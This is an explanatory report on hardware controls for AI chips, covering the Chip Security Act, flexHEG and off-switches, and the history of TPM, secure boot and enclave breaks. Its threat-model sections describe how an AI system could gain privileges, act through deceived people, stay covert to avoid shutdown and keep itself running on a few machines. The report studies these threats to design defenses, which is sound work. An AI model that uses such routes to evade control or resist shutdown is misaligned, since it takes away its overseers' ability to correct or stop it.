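Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Rehman wrote in November that negotiators were still discussing whether to add the Chip Security Act and that the final text was due in December. On December 3, the chair of the Senate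 Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The report does not name the bills. The Chip Security Act had not become law at that point.

The main technical dispute is over whether chipmakers can do what the act asks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes his recollection of how Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions: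 "yeah, of course we can do this". The claim rests on his memory, since the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

It does have some public support, though. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and reports that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, also mentions demonstrations on H100s. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A demonstration shows that the method can work, while the trade associations want it "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Action Fund replies that nobody can validate a system at that scale without first deploying it. Successful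 deployment among cooperative customers would still provide little evidence of how the system would perform against operators who try to deceive it.

Foster still supports licensing and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified license before it could connect. This would be much closer to a dead-man switch than anything in the Chip Security Act, but it would still target smugglers. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, was concerned with AI systems themselves when calling for hardware safety features, including kill switches, at an industry conference in September 2025. Ho argued that software safeguards rely on the assumption that someone can still shut the machine down.

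### How close are the other designs?

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates the readiness of 20 ways of governing AI through computing hardware, including administrative measures that need no new technology. Several appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version is ready before a robust one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, coarse power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
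| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, attestation built on existing enclaves |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip metering, embedded off-switches, flexHEG, licenses that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | No clear path to a working version | Limits on traffic between chips, training runs that several governments must jointly approve |

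Nine of the 20 mechanisms can be deployed now in at least one form. These nine depend on records, inspections, or a company or government refusing to supply someone, and none involves a control on the chip itself. Every mechanism that would make a chip enforce a usage rule against a determined owner is in one of the bottom two rows.

Ansari based these ratings on published papers, not tests, and chose the more cautious assessment where the papers disagreed. The rating for location checks may already be out of date, given the H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's statement that Fleet Intelligence can verify location. Cost is also a minor obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that a delay-based system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

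Test results for the other designs are scarce. Some of flexHEG's proposed rules require recognizing what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers using signs such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But those workloads came from cooperative users, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work.

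Even a finished design would take years to have much effect, because most of the world's accelerators would still be older ones. CNAS estimates that development alone would take 18 months to four years. Ansari notes that the same researchers allow another four years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in flexHEG hardware. If a manufacturer started work in December 2026, these estimates imply widespread use between 2030 and the end of 2034. The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline is far too short for new circuits, so the Commerce Department would have to rely on software, firmware or inspections.

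Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last that long. Governments can put a control into nearly every advanced chip only while a few companies make them, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could produce chips at the required level.

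## Against whom must the control hold?

Most chip security protects a chip's user from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that with hardware-enforced controls, the user may be the attacker. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a control, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. The word can also apply to an AI system, whatever its motives. A threat model has to cover the adversary's access and budget, whether it fears being noticed, and how many chips it needs.

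### A ladder of access

The table lists seven adversaries, roughly in order of how much access they have. One controls a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones.

| Adversary | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | A service's interface: it can send requests, read the replies and time them | The machine's operating system, firmware and circuits |
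| Program running on the chip | Its own data, and whatever it can measure about hardware it shares | Other programs' data, the operating system and firmware |
| Software with administrator or hypervisor rights | Other programs, ordinary memory, settings, and messages to and from the chip | The inside of an enclave, the keys that sign firmware, and fixed circuits |
| Insider with brief physical access | Cables, disks and removable parts, for minutes at a time | Anything that takes a laboratory or a long absence to change |
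| Owner with a laboratory | Every part of the machine, for years, with spare chips to practice on | Keys that others keep elsewhere, and the design of the chips |
| State | All of the above on a large scale, plus spies, legal cover and perhaps secret knowledge of cryptography | Well-guarded keys, and factories it has not infiltrated |
| Party that can alter the design or manufacture | Every chip in a production run, before any control takes effect | Chips from other sources, and the authorizer's private key |

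The last column applies only if the protections work as intended. A flaw in an enclave or in firmware can give an adversary the access of a higher rung.

Distance from a machine doesn't reliably indicate how much access someone has to it. A customer who rents a whole server from another country may have administrator rights on it. Such rentals also let companies use chips they are not allowed to buy, and the US government has tried to stop this. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of Nvidia's B300 accelerators went on sale after a US rule on remote access, and that the company GPU Mart attributes the surge to the rule. If GPU Mart is right, a rule against renting has given people physical access to chips, which lets them open the hardware.

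For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI companies' research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists about 44 methods of attack. The specialists judged it very difficult for weak attackers to compromise a hardware supply chain, because that takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. But some parties may already have such access. Petrie and Aarne note that states bound by a treaty may help to design and build the hardware that verifies it, which gives them a chance to plant subtle weaknesses. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for inspectors to find a hidden change, though it also hinders attackers who are looking for a particular security feature.

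### Where an AI system stands

An AI system starts near the bottom of the ladder because it is a program and cannot physically handle the hardware. It is also more confined than most programs. The software that runs the model determines which operations the chip performs, and the model only produces output. To run code it chooses, the model needs a tool that someone has connected to it, and that code often runs on a different machine from the accelerator. An AI agent may therefore have no more access to its own hardware than a remote user does.

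An AI system's operators can expand its access, for example by giving it administrator rights to manage their servers. If they also have it write firmware or lay out circuits, it helps design the hardware without needing physical access to it. Careful review of its work then matters as much as any barrier on the finished chip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem, in which an internal coding assistant with broad access shows employees information they should not see.

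An AI system could also gain privileges that nobody meant to give it. The RAND specialists rated several methods, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, as feasible even for the least capable attackers, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes. The study was about people stealing secrets, but a program that can issue commands could exploit the same mistakes if it had the skill. Researchers can test for that skill directly.

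The remaining route is through people. Anyone who acts for an AI system, whether a technician it has deceived or an owner who wants it to keep running, brings their own access. The RAND workshop treated bribery, extortion, careless conversation and similar human weaknesses as the most serious class of threat, and an AI system could exploit some of these with words alone. However, each person the system relies on may report it.

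Studying its hardware does not move an AI system up the ladder unless it finds a flaw it can reach from its current rung.

### Covert and overt adversaries

Two adversaries with the same access may behave very differently if only one of them fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale that CNAS introduced. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery, and in an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. The scale assumes that attackers who spend more fear discovery less, which is not always true. An employee on the last day of a job may have no money to spend and no fear of discovery.

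Petrie and Aarne consider how this affects flexHEG in four settings:

- **Domestic oversight.** A company that wants to evade its own government's rules is a covert adversary. Fear of whistleblowers limits it to a few trusted employees. If inspectors visit at random, it must either tamper in ways that are hard to see or confine itself to a few devices that it can report as lost.
- **Treaty verification.** The adversary is a state, and it must be covert, since there is no need to verify the compliance of a state that openly breaks a treaty. It might assign hundreds of specialists to the job. Foreign intelligence services, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging limit what it can do unnoticed.
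- **Treaty enforcement.** Here the hardware is supposed to keep a state to its promises even after the state decides to break them. An overt adversary could put thousands of experts to work on finding flaws, then apply what they found to all its accelerators.
- **Defense of model weights.** Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The chip's owner is now the defender, and the adversary is an outside thief or a rogue employee.

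In Volkswagen's emissions fraud, an example of corporate cheating, dozens of employees worked on software changes that made cars pass tests they should have failed. The case suggests whistleblowers offer less protection than one might hope, at least when the cheating is in software. This small group could copy its work to about 11 million cars, whereas altering each engine by hand would have involved far more people.

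The controls themselves can also be a danger. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a backdoor in flexHEG hardware to disable a rival's accelerators or introduce errors that slow its research. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Petrie likewise requires that nobody be able to use the embedded off-switches to block legitimate work or leak data. A chip's owner therefore has reason to ask whom the authorizer's powers could be used against.

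Ansari sorts adversaries into tiers by type of organization. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-funded non-state groups can also carry out physical attacks, but only on selected chips. States have laboratories that can take chips apart and alter their circuits. Ansari thinks they could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and considers a compromised supply chain the greater danger because a single change there spreads to every chip in the production run.

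For the middle tier, Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per security block leaves room for adequate defenses against fault injection and side channels. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it does little to undermine the design. Even at double the size, all 10,000 blocks together would use only 1 percent of an H100's transistors, and the main version of the block contains no secret for a side channel to leak.

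An AI system could be covert or overt at different times. While its operators can retrain it or shut it down, it has a reason to avoid notice, and logs and inspections may deter it. Logs and inspections would no longer deter it if it came to believe that its operators could not respond, or that they were about to shut it down anyway. A dead-man switch is still useful then, provided the control holds and nobody renews the license, because it doesn't rely on deterrence.

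### One chip or a hundred thousand

An attack that works on one chip may be useless to someone who needs a large cluster. The total cost has two parts:

- total cost = fixed cost + (cost per device × number of devices)

The fixed cost of an attack covers finding a flaw, developing a technique and buying equipment. The cost per device covers labor, machine time and any chips ruined in the process. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software flaw costs $100 million to find and nothing to use, while a laboratory technique costs $1 million to develop and $50,000 for each chip. Attacking one chip with the laboratory technique would cost $1.05 million, compared with $100 million for the software flaw. Attacking 10,000 chips would cost $501 million with the laboratory technique and still $100 million with the software flaw. The software flaw becomes cheaper at about 2,000 chips.

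Stealing a signing key is also a one-time effort, since the thief could then license any chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch.

Petrie's main adversary, a secret billion-dollar project outside any government, wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It can spend up to $100,000 per chip at that scale, but only $10,000 per chip if it wants 100,000 chips, and O'Gara and colleagues put the largest training runs at more than 100,000 H100s. The same division is revealing for the five classes of attacker in the RAND report:

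| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Per chip, for 10,000 | Per chip, for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Lone professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten people, several months | $1 million | $100 | $10 |
| Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year | $10 million | $1,000 | $100 |
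| Top-priority operation by such a power | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | $100,000 | $10,000 |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. Insiders have much less money but start with access, and defending against either group takes a similar investment. Only an attacker with a budget like that in the last row could pay for much laboratory work on every chip in a fleet. Everyone else would need an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat on each chip. Petrie's adversary has the top budget but lacks a state's spies and legal cover.

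A buyer with legal access to the market would have little reason to spend $100,000 to unlock an H100 or a Blackwell Ultra accelerator, because a new one costs less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the 2022 price of an H100 at $34,000. Newer hardware costs more. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian news report, cites analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a rack of Blackwell Ultra accelerators and $6 million to $9 million for a rack of the newer Rubin generation. The Blackwell Ultra rack holds 72 accelerators, so each costs about $56,000, including a share of the rest of the rack. At $10,000, however, unlocking a stolen H100 would cost less than a third of the price of a new one.

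Buyers whom export controls shut out face different prices. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found sellers asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the US price. A standard B300 server contains eight accelerators, so:

- price in China: $3.4 million ÷ 8 = $425,000 per accelerator
- price in the United States: about $71,000 to $85,000 per accelerator
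- premium: about $340,000 to $354,000 per accelerator

A buyer willing to pay that premium could afford Petrie's $100,000 per chip three times over. These are the highest asking prices and may not reflect what people actually pay. Still, they suggest that unlocking a chip could be worth far more than the chip's US price. As long as unlocked chips are on sale, the premium also limits what a buyer would spend to get past a lock.

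No one has measured the cost of defeating an embedded off-switch or a flexHEG enclosure, since neither exists, although researchers have measured the cost of breaking some existing enclaves. But the designs allow some estimates. With 10,000 blocks on each chip in Petrie's embedded design, an attacker would have to disable at least 5,000 of them. A budget of $100,000 per chip would therefore allow at most $20 per block, and a budget of $10,000 at most $2. Each alteration would have to be extremely precise, because advanced chips have features smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools, which use ion beams, can resolve. This calculation does not cover attacks on a flaw that all the blocks share.

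A casing that destroys its contents also raises the cost. If half of all attempts ruin the chip, each success takes two attempts on average and destroys one chip, which adds $34,000 for an H100. Labor is also a constraint. If each chip took one person a day, 100,000 chips would take a ten-person syndicate about 40 years, while RAND's top class, with 1,000 people, could finish in 100 working days. A covert adversary cannot simply hire more people, because each one is a potential whistleblower.

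Ansari calls it economically implausible for a state to alter thousands of chips individually, while Petrie and Aarne think a state could set up a routine process for doing so. In their view, the outcome depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each chip requires. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Those cards had no tamper-resistant casing, so the example shows only that people will modify hardware in bulk when it is profitable and fairly easy. O'Gara and colleagues add that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used in hardware attacks are getting cheaper, so a control that is too expensive to defeat when a chip is sold may become affordable to defeat during the chip's working life.

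Some goals require compromising only one device. Every accelerator that runs a model may hold the same weights, so a thief who extracts them from one need not attack the rest. A stolen attestation key is less useful if each chip has its own, because the thief can then impersonate only that chip. When one device is enough, the fixed cost is almost the whole cost, and a laboratory technique far too slow for a fleet may be good enough.

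An AI system trying to keep itself running might also need only a few machines, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Petrie's standard of 10,000 chips was meant for large unauthorized projects and gives little assurance here. AI could also lower the fixed cost, which includes analysis, relative to the cost of altering each chip. A group with many copies of a capable system might do the analytical work of a much larger team, but it would still need people and equipment to alter chips one at a time.

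### How secure is secure enough?

No control has to withstand every adversary. O'Gara and colleagues call a device "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it, and "tamper-resistant" if tampering is too expensive for some of those attackers but not all. The same casing could therefore be tamper-proof in a company's own data center but only tamper-resistant in the hands of a hostile state.

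Petrie and Aarne consider a control secure enough if circumventing it is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They include the risk of being caught in that calculation, so inspections and rewards for whistleblowers can make up for weaker hardware. This keeps the defender's costs manageable. As a rough guess, they think developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with strong support from the top. On a $34,000 chip, that would be $340 to $6,800.

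They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, which they say made secret violations riskier through impromptu inspections. It is a poor example because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining. Ansari's preferred model, nuclear safeguards, is more encouraging because international inspectors regularly visit declared sites. Ansari would require controls to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and to leave detectable evidence when a state cheats. Such evidence is no use against a state that has openly abandoned a treaty, and that state may expect a military advantage that no realistic cost per chip would outweigh.

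Both standards assume an adversary that weighs costs against benefits, which may not describe an AI system. Such a system may have no money to lose, and is limited by its access and perhaps by the risk of being noticed. Against an AI system, a control is secure enough if it holds against every kind of attack the system could plausibly carry out, including through people who help it. Expensive casings add little protection until the system has such help, whereas a firmware flaw that software can reach could matter from the start.

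## How have TPMs and secure boot held up?

TPMs have been in ordinary computers for more than 20 years, and researchers have broken them at almost every level of access. Most of the attacks assume a thief who wants the data on a stolen laptop, rather than an owner who wants to escape a rule. But such a thief has much the same access as a hostile owner, and TPMs contain the parts that a license check would need, such as protected keys, counters and signed firmware.

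A TPM can be a separate chip on the motherboard or a firmware TPM, which runs on a small security processor inside the main processor. Researchers usually test both kinds with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft Windows. By default, the TPM releases BitLocker's disk key without a password if its record of the start-up matches the expected one.

### Flaws that needed no physical access

One attack needed only a public key generated by the TPM, with no contact with the TPM itself. An RSA public key contains a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. The matching private key stays secret only as long as nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *n*. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found in *ROCA* that Infineon's security chips, including TPMs, had been choosing primes with a recognizable structure since at least 2012. Anyone with one of these public keys could therefore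 calculate the private key on rented computers, for at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

The researchers noticed the pattern by studying a large collection of keys that the chips had produced, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. Affected chips had passed both US and international certification. Infineon had eight months' notice before publication, and major computer makers released updates. But an update could not strengthen keys that a chip had already generated, so owners had to replace those as well. RSA itself was sound, and Nemec and colleagues found nothing wrong with the same chips' elliptic-curve keys, another common type.

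ROCA showed that analysis alone can reveal a secret thought to be out of reach. A licensing regulator's public key would be in every chip, so the scheme's security would depend on how well the regulator had generated the private key, even if it guarded that key carefully.

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that timing measurements alone could reveal the private signing keys in some TPMs. Each elliptic-curve signature uses a fresh secret number, and these TPMs finished sooner when that number was small, so an attacker with enough timings could work out the key. Software on the same machine recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM in under two minutes, after about 1,300 signatures. Recovering the key from a separate STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000 signatures. The researchers also recovered a server's key from another computer by timing 45,000 logins over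 a small local network, where timings are much cleaner than over the internet.

Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released a firmware update in November 2019, nine months after the report. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected TPM, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it in September 2019. Engineers already knew how to prevent such leaks. The flawed STMicroelectronics chip had still been certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, even though the requirements explicitly covered timing attacks.

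One mistake in TPM code can spread through the industry because manufacturers reuse reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard. AMD's security notice *TPM Reference Implementation* describes a 2025 flaw in that code that could let ordinary applications read data stored in a TPM. In August 2026, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, disclosed two more in *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage*. Software with privileged access to the TPM could exploit them to forge attestations that appeared to come from a genuine device.

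AMD and Intel confirmed that the 2026 flaws, which Intel's researchers had reported, affected their products. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, the company began sending corrected firmware to computer makers in May, three months before the public announcement, and sent the last of its fixes in August. Owners then had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to pass the update on. CERT/CC's notice, last revised on August 12, still listed the status of 31 of the 37 organizations it had contacted as unknown, including Nvidia's.

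These flaws matter most for controls on an AI system. An AI agent with administrator rights on a server could have the access that the 2026 flaws require, and forged attestations would undermine any rule that relies on a chip to report what it is running. But manufacturers could repair all the flaws described so far with new code, except where an owner kept using a weak key.

### Keys in transit

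A TPM that is separate from the processor has to send it the disk key over connections on the motherboard. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) showed that someone who opened up the computer could read the key in transit, using a device that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico* covered a faster and cheaper version of the attack, which took less than a minute once the researcher had built the device. In both cases, the encryption was intact and the TPM released the key as designed.

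Encrypting the connection stops this kind of eavesdropping, but it doesn't help against a weakness discovered in 2004. A TPM's record of the start-up resets only when the TPM restarts, and the design assumes that the rest of the computer restarts at the same time. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) showed that this assumption still fails on a recent laptop and a recent desktop. With less than ten minutes of physical access and at most $5 of equipment, they got each TPM to accept a false record and release the disk key.

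Some motherboards may link the two restarts, but Werling and colleagues consider the weakness inherent in separate TPMs and want new computers to have the TPM inside the processor. Owners of existing machines can protect themselves by requiring a PIN at start-up. The TPM then won't release the key based on its record alone, and the attack failed against this defense.

### Secrets and counters in firmware TPMs

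Moving the TPM into the processor removes the exposed connection but makes the TPM only as secure as the processor around it. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted a secret unique to each AMD processor by injecting faults through the supply voltage. That secret gave them access to everything the firmware TPM had stored. The attack took two to three hours of physical access to the machine and less than $200 of equipment. Because the secret is permanent, a second attack on the same machine would take only about 15 minutes.

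AMD could not repair the processors it had already sold, because the fix required changes to the hardware or to permanent start-up code. Some disks remained safe, depending on how the encryption software used the owner's PIN or password. BitLocker makes the PIN part of the encryption, so an attacker who has extracted the TPM's contents still has to guess it. Jacob and colleagues estimated that guessing would take half a second for a four-digit PIN, 34 minutes for a typical ten-character password and 2.1 years for a 20-character one. A popular Linux tool, systemd-cryptenroll, instead relied on the TPM to check the PIN, so the researchers didn't need the PIN once they had the TPM's contents.

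BitLocker derived its key partly from the PIN, whereas the Linux tool used its PIN only for a yes-or-no decision. A license check is also a yes-or-no decision, so it depends on circuits that carry out the decision correctly even when someone disturbs them. That is a reason to repeat the check in many places, as Petrie's embedded off-switches do.

The TPM case most similar to a usage meter came in November 2026. Windows permits four-digit PINs because the TPM counts wrong guesses and, after 32 of them, allows only one more every ten minutes. A firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it stores the count in encrypted form on a separate memory chip. Encryption prevents an attacker from altering the count, but the attacker can still restore an old copy. Many newer memory chips therefore include a counter that can only go up, which the processor uses to recognize an outdated copy.

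Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, found two separate flaws in this arrangement. Memory chips from Winbond, the leading supplier, leaked a secret key when the researchers disturbed their voltage, and AMD's processors did not confirm that the counter had actually gone up. Either flaw allowed someone with physical access and cheap equipment to keep restoring the old count. For a four-digit PIN, the longest possible search shrank dramatically:

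- with the ten-minute wait: 10,000 PINs × 10 minutes ≈ 69 days
- after the attack: 10,000 PINs ÷ 4.14 per minute ≈ 40 hours

The real difference was larger because the tested laptop imposed a two-hour wait, not the ten minutes in Microsoft's documentation. At that rate, the search would have taken 833 days. Against BitLocker with a six-digit PIN, the attack reduced the maximum search time from 19 years to 20 days.

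When the paper appeared, no manufacturer had committed to fixing the flaws. Werling and colleagues believe AMD could fix its flaws with a firmware update, while Winbond would have to change its chips. Microsoft promised to raise its recommended minimum for the Windows PIN to six digits, which would lengthen the 40 hours to 168 days. Two AMD desktops without the counter were easier to attack because they accepted an old copy. Intel machines without the counter rejected the old copy, apparently because of an older method built into Intel's hardware.

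A license meter likewise relies on a number that the owner can't reset to an earlier value, and this case suggests keeping that number inside the processor. Petrie's firmware design would keep it there, and the main version of the embedded off-switch needs no permanent record.

### Opening the chip

An attacker can also cut into a separate TPM. In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a chip security specialist, showed that he could read the secrets inside an Infineon chip used for TPMs. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reported that the work took six months and would cost about $200,000 commercially. Tarnovsky needed an ion-beam workstation and ruined many cheap practice chips. After that, each new chip took six or seven hours.

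Infineon said it had known such an attack was possible and considered the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", as quoted in CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. The Trusted Computing Group said it had never claimed physical attacks were impossible. Neither offered a fix, and one was unlikely for chips already in use.

Infineon's argument is reasonable for laptops but weaker for a fleet of AI chips. At six or seven hours per chip, one workstation running around the clock would need seven or eight years to get through 10,000 chips, but 50 workstations could finish in under two months. That effort is too much for most companies but within a state's means, as Petrie and Aarne suspect. However, the estimate is for a 2010 security chip. An AI accelerator has much finer circuits, and Petrie's design would require thousands of alterations to each one.

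None of these attacks on TPMs broke the mathematics of RSA, elliptic-curve signatures or hashing. ROCA exploited badly chosen primes, and TPM-FAIL exploited differences in how long signing took. Other attacks read a key in transit, reset a counter to an old value or extracted secrets directly from the silicon. This supports the decision to base licenses on digital signatures, but a sound signature scheme is little evidence that the finished chip will resist attack.

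### Start-up code that nobody can change

Secure boot begins with permanent code that neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can replace, so a flaw in that code lasts as long as the device. Jacob and colleagues point to one in AMD's first two generations of Zen processors that let them extract the chip's secrets without disturbing the voltage. They note that on some machines privileged software might provide enough access to do this, but they had not worked out the remaining steps needed to read a firmware TPM on those processors. AMD corrected the flaw in later generations but could not fix the chips it had already sold.

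Two better-known flaws of this kind could be exploited with only a cable and physical access to the device. In 2018, researchers disclosed one in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the first Nintendo Switch consoles. In 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for iPhones from the 4S to the X. Both flaws let anyone holding the device run code its manufacturer had not approved, and Nintendo and Apple could fix them only in devices not yet made. Checkm8 had to be rerun after every restart, which made it less useful to a thief but was little obstacle to an owner.

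The first Xbox One is the best evidence that a manufacturer can do much better. Microsoft released the console in 2013 and had to protect it against its own buyers, many of whom wanted to run copied games. Its defenses held for over 12 years, according to Pure Xbox (2026). In 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses, which used fault injection to take control of the processor's permanent start-up code.

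Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the number of restarts in such a campaign at about 100,000 to several million. Some of the protection came from secrecy. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), Gaasedelen could not see what was happening inside the console and had to develop new tools to find out. Now that the method is public, others can start from what he learned. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

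Twelve years is more than twice the five-year working life that Petrie assumes for an AI chip, so a similar level of protection might be enough for a license check. But attackers have more to gain from breaking an AI chip. A console costs a few hundred dollars, while asking prices in China suggest that access to a single restricted accelerator could be worth more than $300,000 above its normal price. A buyer facing that premium would have reason to pay for far more than one researcher's time, and to keep any success secret. Gaasedelen's breach was only the first public one, and people would still have thought the console was secure if someone had broken it secretly before then.

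### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to limit what customers do with its processors. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned money by computing huge numbers of hashes, and their demand had made graphics cards scarce. Notebookcheck reported that the limiter held the card to 25 million hashes a second, about half its normal rate. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of the protection as a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software that lets an operating system use the card.

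Within weeks, Nvidia published a driver for software developers that lifted the mining limit. Notebookcheck put the card's speed with this driver at 45 to 50 million hashes a second. The driver was free to download and required no special equipment or skill. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The company withdrew it, but other people had already copied it, and PC Gamer judged the limiter almost irrelevant from then on. The driver worked only in some configurations, so the limit may still have inconvenienced a few miners.

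The limiter was a much weaker control than the proposed licenses. It had no outside authorizer, it relied partly on ordinary software, and Nvidia had designed it to influence the market for graphics cards, not to restrain a state. But the episode shows that a control can fail without anyone attacking it, because the manufacturer can lift the limit and may do so by accident. An AI system bound by such a limit could have removed it without studying its hardware if it had permission to install a driver.

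A license check in firmware would be exposed to the same kind of mistake. That is an argument for the CNAS version, in which a chip stops working until its owner installs the latest fixes.

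## How have secure enclaves held up?

Researchers have broken the secure enclaves in Intel and AMD processors many times. Some attacks need only privileged software, which an AI agent could run if its operators had put it in charge of a server. Others also need someone to open the server and fit a small device inside. The server's owner can do that at leisure, but an AI system would need a person's help.

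Nearly all of the record concerns three products. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, protects part of a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP came later and protect an entire virtual machine, even from the hypervisor that runs it. Each is supposed to keep data secret, prevent outsiders from changing it, and produce attestations that a remote party can trust. A thief mostly wants the secret data, while an owner trying to escape a rule has more use for a false attestation.

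### Attacks that needed only software

Three attacks on SGX show how enclaves have failed. Foreshadow (Van Bulck et al., 2018) let other software on the same machine read an enclave's secrets, sometimes without administrator rights. Plundervolt (Murdock et al., 2019) needed administrator rights and injected faults that made an enclave produce wrong results. It used only software, though fault injection usually requires someone with equipment at the machine. SGAxe (van Schaik et al., 2020) used software to steal the keys SGX machines use for attestation, as Foreshadow had also done.

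Intel responded to all three with updates to firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its manufacturer can replace. After Foreshadow and SGAxe, affected machines also needed new attestation keys, because an update can't make a leaked key secret again.

More recent software attacks have concentrated on SEV-SNP, with at least six published between October 2025 and November 2026. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) reported a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that could give an attacker control of a virtual machine under certain conditions, and AMD released updates for it. Fabricked gave a malicious cloud host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestations (Tom's Hardware). *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) gained the same access to memory with only hypervisor privileges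 and worked every time on the two processors tested. AMD accepted that Staleus was within its threat model and issued an advisory.

The last two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in the same week of November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that Mior needs a plug-in device, such as a graphics card, and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, still classes the attack as software-only. A team at ETH Zurich used Mior to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious virtual machine attest that it was a harmless one. The researchers tested a single chip from AMD's Zen 5 generation and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

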